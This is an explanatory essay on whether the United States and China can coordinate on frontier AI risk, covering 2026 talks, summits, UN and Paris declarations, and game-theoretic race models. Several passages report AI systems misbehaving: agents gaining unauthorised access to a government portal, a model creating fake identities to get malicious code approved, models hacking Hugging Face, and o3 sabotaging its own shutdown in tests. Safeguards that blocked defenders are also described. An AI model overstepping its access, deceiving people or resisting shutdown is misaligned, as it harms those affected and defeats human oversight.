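# Whether states can coordinate on AI risk, and what would make dual-track and structural approaches politically viable

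## What states would have to agree on, and what they have agreed so far

International coordination on AI risk is the effort by governments to agree on limits to dangerous artificial intelligence. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and centres on the United States and China, whose companies build most of them. The two governments see each other as rivals in AI, but in 2026 they opened a formal dialogue about its risks, while other states, the United Nations and AI companies produced their own declarations and plans.

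People who think rivals could go further have proposed two broad approaches. Under a dual-track approach, a state negotiates limits with its rival while continuing to compete with it or deny it technology. Under a structural approach, governments change incentives, supply chains, institutions and defences so that safety depends less on promises of restraint. Either approach requires deciding what the parties would agree to, and an "agreement on AI" can be anything from a hotline to a ban on a kind of research.

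### The dangers

Misuse, the most familiar danger, occurs when an AI system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. Governments that distrust each other can still share an interest in preventing misuse, since terrorists and criminals threaten them all. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, his first example of a rule that every country could accept was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

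Loss of control is a different problem, in which an AI system acts in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot easily stop. In the extreme case, a system improves itself and permanently escapes human correction. Smaller cases have already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed OpenAI's management for that attack and said the laboratories must answer for their own conduct, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*,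 a report on his plans for talks with China.

The remaining danger is conflict between states. Armed forces might hand decisions to software that escalates faster than commanders can follow, or one government might fear that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. The dangers also overlap. If an American company's agent got loose inside a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have little time to work out whether it was an accident or an attack. Bessent has said that he wants the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

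To guard against misuse, a government mostly has to police its own territory. To guard against loss of control, it has to restrain its own companies, which it may see as national champions. To reduce the risk of conflict, it has to accept limits on its own armed forces, and the two states' interests are furthest apart on these limits.

### Limits on development, deployment and military use

A development limit is a rule on what AI may be trained or researched. The usual example is a cap on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. A deployment limit is a rule on which finished systems may be released or used, by whom and for what. For example, governments could forbid a company to release a model until outside testers had found that it could not guide a novice through making a pathogen. A rule on military use restricts what armed forces may delegate to AI. In Lima in November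 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed one such principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Negotiators can define a limit on AI development by the amount of compute used in training. Engineers estimate this for a standard language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six, which is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models whose developers have extra duties. A compute threshold may be a crude measure of danger, and verifying compliance is a separate problem, but both sides can know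 what they have agreed to.

A rule on military use can likewise specify a decision, such as the order to launch a missile, and the officer who must make it. Deployment of a general-purpose system is much harder to define. Two governments that wanted to ban the deployment of any AI system capable of helping to make a biological weapon would first have to agree on what counts as deployment. A company can sell access to a model through a website, publish an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), or keep the model in-house for its own research. The in-house model may be the most powerful of all, even though no customer uses it.

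A drug regulator approves a medicine for a named condition, but users of a general-purpose model choose its purpose after release, one request at a time. Much of what helps a vaccine researcher would also help someone making a weapon. People can also retrain an open-weight model or connect it to new tools, so a model that passed a test in March may be able to do more by June.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this problem. Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend themselves. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the team turned to an open model from China instead, Roytburg reported. The safeguards were meant to stop attackers, but they blocked the defenders because both groups make much the same requests. Delangue's business is built on open models, so he has an interest in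 what people conclude from the incident. The difficulty is still real, and a treaty would face it too.

States could regulate procedure and keep the list of forbidden uses short. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary on what the US-China AI talks should take up next, Gilad Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Governments could then agree on the tests without first agreeing on every use. They would still have to settle which models need testing and what happens when one fails.

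### Five degrees of coordination

Agreements also differ in how tightly they bind the parties. The table lists five degrees of commitment and illustrates most of them with a cap on training compute.

| Degree | What each government undertakes | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | To tell the other side certain things | Each warns the other of serious accidents, or reports its largest training runs |
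| Declaring shared norms | To affirm a principle in public | Both declare that AI should stay under human control |
| Promising restraint | To refrain from a named act, on its word alone | Both pledge not to train any model above a set amount of compute |
| Accepting verified limits | To keep a limit and let others check | The same cap, with inspectors or monitoring equipment at data centres |
| Accepting enforced limits | To keep a checked limit and bear agreed penalties for a breach | The same cap and checks, with the loss of chip supplies for a violator |

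Politicians blur the distinction between a norm and a promise of restraint most often. A promise names an act, so an outsider could in principle point to a breach, whereas nobody could show that a government had violated a norm such as the principle that AI should serve humanity. Verification lets one party check whether another is keeping an agreement, using evidence that does not depend on the other side's word.

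Legal form is a separate matter, because a non-binding statement can contain a precise promise and a binding treaty can contain only vague principles. A higher degree also doesn't always do more good. A hotline between governments could prevent a war if it works during a crisis, while a limit on something trivial would prevent nothing, however thoroughly it is inspected.

### The United States and China in 2026

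American and Chinese officials had met to discuss AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The present talks began with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, in answer to a question at a daily briefing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither government's readout (the official summary of a meeting) explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

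Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and China's commerce ministry later said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the exchange among consultations on economic and trade issues. So the officials who negotiate tariffs are also handling AI incidents. This means that officials with real authority are discussing AI, but also that a trade dispute could stall the talks. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to begin work on protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors.

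Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments published texts at the end. The texts agree on three points: a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in the autumn, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two versions, which ChinaTechNews quoted side by side, differ slightly. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and said that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote of "AI" and said "in November 2026". The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new name, but Chinese officials still wrote "AI" in their own text the next day.

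The channel's vague terms matter more than its name. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, which would still leave each side to judge whether its own incidents qualify. It was also unclear what notifications each government would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Seven weeks later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

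The September texts therefore count as a weak form of information exchange. The two governments agreed to build a channel but did not publicly commit to using it within a set number of hours or for any particular kind of event. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing anything about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which one American company's models attacked another company.

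China's foreign ministry said that China and the US had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, the Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The memorandum bears on the danger of conflict, but it would be another exchange of information and is not specific to AI.

The leaders' statements in September were further apart than the texts. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to jointly guard against the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. He also said that they should each develop their strengths and stop guarding against one another, which reads as a complaint about American technology restrictions. According to the same readout, Trump said that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking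 about it. Roytburg reported that Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then said that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan quoted him.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, ChinaTechNews reported. This was more concrete than anything in the September texts. If both governments tested for the same things in the same way, they would have part of what they need for a deployment limit, though sharing methods commits neither to act on the results.

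### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Two claims about AI came out of the meeting, both from the American side.

The first was about guardrails. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China three days earlier. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also spoke against global regulation that could constrain AI at the APEC gathering on the day of the meeting. Because the two leaders did not define the guardrails, their agreement is a shared norm at most.

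The other claim, about weapons, came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) has the fullest version of the statement, in which Bessent adds that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

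Read strictly, that addition is a promise of restraint, because it names something neither side would do. But the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A person who has thirty seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved". Bessent did not say which actions are "major", so a government could decide for itself whether drone strikes, cyberattacks and missile defence count. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

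The Chinese account does not contain the military pledge. In Xinhua's full Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), published on the day of the meeting, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention guardrails or military decisions. The joint commitment it records is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", which Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports in English. The Chinese readout uses the term "super intelligence" once, when reporting Trump's remarks, and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

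Bessent may have reported a real agreement, since governments choose what goes into a readout and "always under human control" is broad enough to cover armed forces. But Beijing's account of the meeting leaves out the specific pledge on major military actions, so other governments would find it hard to hold Beijing to it. The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was firmer because both governments included it in their own readouts. The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting both support a norm of human control over AI, but Bessent is so far the only source for the pledge on major military actions.

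### Whether the November round took place

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the dialogue session promised for November took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen about two months later to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. A week later, after the summit had ended, Caixin's caption to Abiri's commentary still said the next session was set for November, without giving a date or result. The full Chinese readout of the summit does not mention a session.

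The two governments may have counted the summit as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the White House's wording, an "exchange" by November, allows that reading. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or missed the date. As of early December, there is no published list of incidents, no shared testing method and no protocol for the channel attributable to a November round.

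### Declarations and negotiations among other states

Outside the bilateral talks, the text that comes closest to covering frontier models is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to have models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

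The Call combines information exchange, in the form of alerts, with a loose promise about testing procedure. Outside testing provides part of what verification requires, which is evidence that does not depend on a company's own claims. But the signatories have not agreed on a test result that would keep a model off the market, so testers have no limit to check against. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets each signatory decide when to allow outside testing.

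Governments went a little further on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the delegates left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

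So far, the Geneva decision only obliges governments to negotiate. The negotiations could eventually produce a promise of restraint, or even a verified limit. But they concern how weapons choose targets, so a state could accept every rule the experts propose and still train frontier models at full speed.

The UN General Assembly set up two standing bodies for AI more generally in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on what AI does and may do but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and other parties a place to compare approaches, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both belong under information exchange. A common account of the risks has some value in itself, because governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are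 unlikely to negotiate over it. Roytburg quotes Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chaired the panel, as telling the Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". That is a higher standard than either president has set, because it would require someone to show that AI remains under control.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks, to be developed within a year and backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight could amount to verification, depending on its powers. But a Secretary-General cannot commit member states, and two months earlier Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

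China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and China launched a year later. Roytburg counts 29 countries in it, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) described AI partnerships between China and 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, which is consistent with Roytburg's count if that includes China. Beijing has presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it.

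That purpose is in tension with most proposals for limits. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". States in that position worry most about being excluded, and they would see a cap that froze the current ranking of AI capabilities as making their exclusion permanent. Roytburg describes the organisation as promoting cooperation and access, which puts it somewhere between information exchange and shared norms. It would still matter to any later agreement, because if the United States and China negotiated a limit alone, they would have to persuade these countries to join or proceed without them.

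### How far the agreements reach

None of these steps is a verified limit on frontier AI, because states have not agreed on a limit to verify. The September texts contain no limits, the Shenzhen guardrails have no agreed content, and the Paris signatories left out common risk limits. Only the Geneva delegates have a mandate to write rules of conduct, and those rules concern weapons.

Governments have also moved in the reverse of the order Amodei suggested to the Security Council. He wanted them to begin with narrow prohibitions that every country could accept, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing began with the alerts. Their order is defensible because a warning line costs little, reveals no secrets and requires no company to stop anything, so two governments that distrust each other can agree to it quickly. For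 the same reasons, their agreement on it is weak evidence that they would accept a limit. None of these texts names a model, an amount of compute or a capability that either government would give up.

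## Why rival states might refuse a limit that would benefit both

The United States and China did not agree on any limit on frontier AI in 2026. Perhaps neither wants one, but two governments can also refuse a limit that both prefer to an open race, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when rivals are in that position and when they only believe they are.

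### A two-state example

In a simple model, two states must each decide whether to race to build the most dangerous kind of AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 6, in arbitrary units, from safer uses of the technology. If only one races, it gains 10 and its rival gains nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing, for an average of 5. Racing may also end in a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, in which case each state loses 50, whichever of them caused it.

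A state's expected payoff is its gain minus 50 times the probability of catastrophe. If one state races alone at a 5% risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 10 − 0.05 × 50, or 7.5, while the state that held back has an expected payoff of −2.5. The table shows every case under two estimates of the risk.

| What happens | Gain before risk | Payoff at 5% risk (lone race) and 10% (joint race) | Payoff at 10% risk (lone race) and 15% (joint race) |
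|---|---|---|---|
| The state races alone | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| The state holds back, its rival races | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |

With the lower estimate, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state 7.5 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 0 instead of −2.5 if its rival races. So both race and get 0, although both could have had 6 by holding back. Promises don't help, since each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

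With the higher estimate, the two states face an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if and only if it expects the same from the other. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 6 from restraint and 5 from racing, so it no longer gains by cheating. Racing is still the better choice if the rival races. Two states that fear the other will race can therefore both end up racing, but if both expect restraint, neither has a reason to race.

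Whether states hold back depends as much on their beliefs about risk as on trust. When the risk of a lone race is 8%, racing alone has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 6, the same as mutual restraint. Below 8%, a state does better by racing, however much it trusts its rival. Above 8%, it does better by holding back if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and the confidence it needs falls as the risk rises. If the risk is 10% when one state races and 15% when both do, it must be at least 71% sure. If those risks are 15% and 20%, 42% is enough.

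The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and a race can start even if only one of them believes the lower figures. That government will race whatever the other does. If the other government knows this, it will race too, even though it believes the higher figures and thinks the race is a terrible bet, because racing gives it −2.5 and holding back gives it −5.

### Where other models put the switch

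Those payoffs are only illustrative, but researchers who set the game up differently find the same switch. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a probability x of finishing first, where x is less than one half.

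A country that accelerates alone adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected reward, where A and B are the values of first and second place and x is a cautious country's chance of beating one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared cost, c, and an assurance game if it is less than c. For example, if first place is worth 80 more than second and x is one in four, accelerating alone adds 20, so a shared cost above 20 would leave the country worse off.

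Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose repeatedly. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they can punish a cheat in the next round. AGI weakens this threat because its arrival ends the game. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that risks which accumulate over time can create conditions for cooperation.

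*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simpler version. Its threshold depends only on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good victory would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to produce an assurance game. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a state that holds back when its rival does too gives up a chance of victory but does not lose. A reader replied that some leaders might value victory enormously, for example because superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could let them escape ageing. This is a fair objection to the numbers, but it doesn't change the structure of the argument.

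*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for unequal states and for uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, evenly matched states facing a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where each would pause if it were confident the other would too. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because states have less reason to race when they are less sure of succeeding.

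When states are unequal, unlike in the symmetrical example, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. This would worry an American president more than a Chinese one. Whether this happens depends on how hostile the laggard is. In the model behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

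### What rivals know about each other

Governments can also choose how far to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this choice that many later ones extend. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

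A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Each team lowers its safety level, s, in response to the others until no team would gain by lowering it further. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, they stop at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1, where µ is larger when skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Hostility and extra competitors therefore make the race more dangerous, while a larger µ makes it safer.

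The model's surprising result concerns information. The table shows the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so two closely matched teams drop nearly all their precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, but they seldom win. In the first row, having five teams instead of two would raise the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 60%.

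Armstrong and colleagues' result implies that openness between Washington and Beijing would be dangerous, but it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part, which reverses most of the result. States that learn about each other may discover that they are close and race harder, or that they are far apart and relax. The second effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. The paper uses the race for the atomic bomb as an example of ignorance doing harm. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

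Both models concern knowledge of who is ahead. In an assurance game, states instead need to know whether the rival is holding back, and an agreement could in principle reveal that without revealing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than total defeat, which makes racing more attractive in their model.

### Two arguments that agreement is impossible

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the most uncompromising case against a limit. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that each sees AI as a means of getting its own. In their view, Beijing favours AI arms control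 because it intends to cheat. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies escaped it. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in general-purpose models and the hardware to run them.

Dodge and Hochberg also think that negotiators misunderstand what they would be controlling. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no visible change in anybody's inventory. On this view, states really compete over inputs such as chips, factories, electricity and engineers, and the United States and its allies control the scarcest of these, perhaps for another five to ten years. Washington should therefore deny them to China and go as fast as it can. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's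 AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument.)

The London policy institute Chatham House reached a similar conclusion in 2026 without assuming bad faith. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, since it can regulate at home whenever it likes. China cannot accept inspectors who want access to confidential models and training processes. The European Union and Britain have turned from safety towards competitiveness, and poorer countries want access to AI more than they want rules for it. The UN cannot override its members, and it works by consensus, so it tends to adopt whatever the least willing government will accept. The United States has meanwhile left several international bodies, and China is building its own.

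Chatham House concludes that binding coordination looks difficult, if not impossible, "under current conditions", but allows that a crisis might change those conditions. Dodge and Hochberg allow for coordination only if Beijing's aims change. Chatham House describes global talks as at a standstill, which is slightly too bleak now that Washington and Beijing have opened a dialogue. Together, the two arguments rest on four premises: that a lead in AI would be decisive, that the rival would cheat, that leaders disagree about the risk, and that private companies hold the technology.

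### The value of a lead

If a lead in AI brought lasting dominance, a government would have a strong reason to race and a stronger one to fear losing. That fear would itself make restraint harder. Suppose that losing the race gave a state a payoff of -20 instead of 0. At risks of 10% and 15%, the example would still be an assurance game, but a state would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back, up from 71%, before it held back too.

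Some people also see a lead as a source of safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to make AI safe and then negotiate from strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan would work only if China watched without attacking, and then either submitted or lost a war whose damage the United States could bear. The American government would also have to be willing to use the lead for safety.

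It is unclear how decisive a lead would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual attack. If a lone racer in the two-state example gained only 7 instead of 10, a 2% risk would be enough to remove the temptation to race.

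In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, argues that no state can be confident of winning, because resolving one source of uncertainty would leave several others. Experts disagree about what current systems can do, and new methods keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power. Sudden jumps become more likely as AI speeds up its own development. Governments also don't know what their rivals know. For example, the Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023. Even a technical lead may not lead to military superiority, since new weapons often behave unexpectedly in war.

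Drexler then considers what would happen if the uncertainty ended. A government could be in most danger just when it became confident of victory, because a rival that saw itself losing might regard defeat as a threat to its existence and take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. He mentions a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centres without directly harming people.

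*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, turns this into a general objection to racing: the more power superintelligence would give a state, the harder it would be to win the race safely. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival has good reason to attack before it is finished, and losing control of it would be a disaster. Their AI Frontiers article based on that report, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), adds a domestic danger, which is that the few people who controlled such a system would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the army.

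These arguments weaken the premise considerably, but they do not remove the temptation to race. A leader who cannot be sure of winning also cannot be sure that the rival will fail, and may race as insurance. This is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, thinks that a long period of ambiguity about AI would make miscalculation more likely. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Drexler gives governments good reasons to doubt that they would win, but those reasons will discourage racing only if governments believe them.

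### Cheating

Dodge and Hochberg state as fact that Beijing intends to cheat, citing China's record on trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. But a government that would cheat on one treaty may keep another if cheating on it would be more dangerous. In an assurance game, a state that expects its rival to comply loses by breaking the agreement. So to claim that China would cheat is partly to claim that Chinese leaders think the risk is small or the prize very large.

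The public evidence does not clearly show that the United States and China are racing each other to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

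There is evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's ambitions are not state policy, but that distinction would do little to reassure a suspicious American official. Rendall and colleagues limit their finding to what China does "at any rate in public", and warn that Beijing may begin to race if it comes to believe that Washington is racing.

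Dodge and Hochberg also say that China is behind, which complicates their point about cheating. If China benefits from a limit that slows the United States, it would lose that benefit when Washington discovered the cheating and walked away. Beijing might still cheat if it expected to go unnoticed, so much depends on detection. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection with Fearon, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so mixed that effective monitoring would expose each side's secrets.

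Katzke and Futerman answer that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary AI work because it would need so much computing power and electricity. They also argue that verification need not be perfect, since states that greatly fear a race will tolerate some doubt about each other. In the two-state example, the required confidence falls from 71% to 42% as the estimated risk rises. Monitoring that leaves a lot of doubt could therefore be enough for governments that see a large danger, but useless to those that see a small one.

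### Estimates of the risk

According to Chatham House, international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk, and the means of reaching one are weakening. People trust governments, media and scientific institutions less than they did, and they get their facts from different sources. AI makes this harder because researchers are still learning how to interpret what happens inside a model. Developers also run most of the technical tests, and they have commercial and security reasons to keep the results private.

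Experts disagree widely too. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which the typical researcher puts the chance of human extinction from AI at around 5%. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. In the two-state example, where the game changes at 8%, some of these researchers would be playing a prisoner's dilemma and others an assurance game.

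Governments' estimates of the risk can differ, as long as both are above the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile. If one president put the risk of a lone race at 10% and another put it at 40%, neither would gain by cheating on a rival who kept the agreement. Each would also have to know that the other was worried, which is harder than being worried. A leader who wanted a rival to slow down would talk up the danger whether or not they believed in it, so speeches alone are poor evidence. Acts that require a sacrifice, such as delaying one's own system, would be better evidence.

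Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving in the right direction. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and a 2024 agreement by 11 countries and the EU to link their AI safety institutes. These events show that worry spread quickly, but most of the evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and governments there have since changed course. At the Paris summit in February 2025, as Dodge and Hochberg recall, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

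Dodge and Hochberg's article gives a reason to take the risk more seriously than they do in their conclusion. They describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They write that such systems are developing, in lay terms, "a mind of their own". If so, the risk of both countries racing should be considered, but they recommend maximum speed without estimating that risk or weighing it against the downside of China gaining ground.

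### Private companies

Governments may be unable to promise restraint on behalf of companies they barely understand. Chatham House supports this premise with spending figures. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. Regulators cannot match the companies' salaries or computing power, and in most cases they cannot force them to reveal their training data or safety tests, so they depend on what developers choose to tell them.

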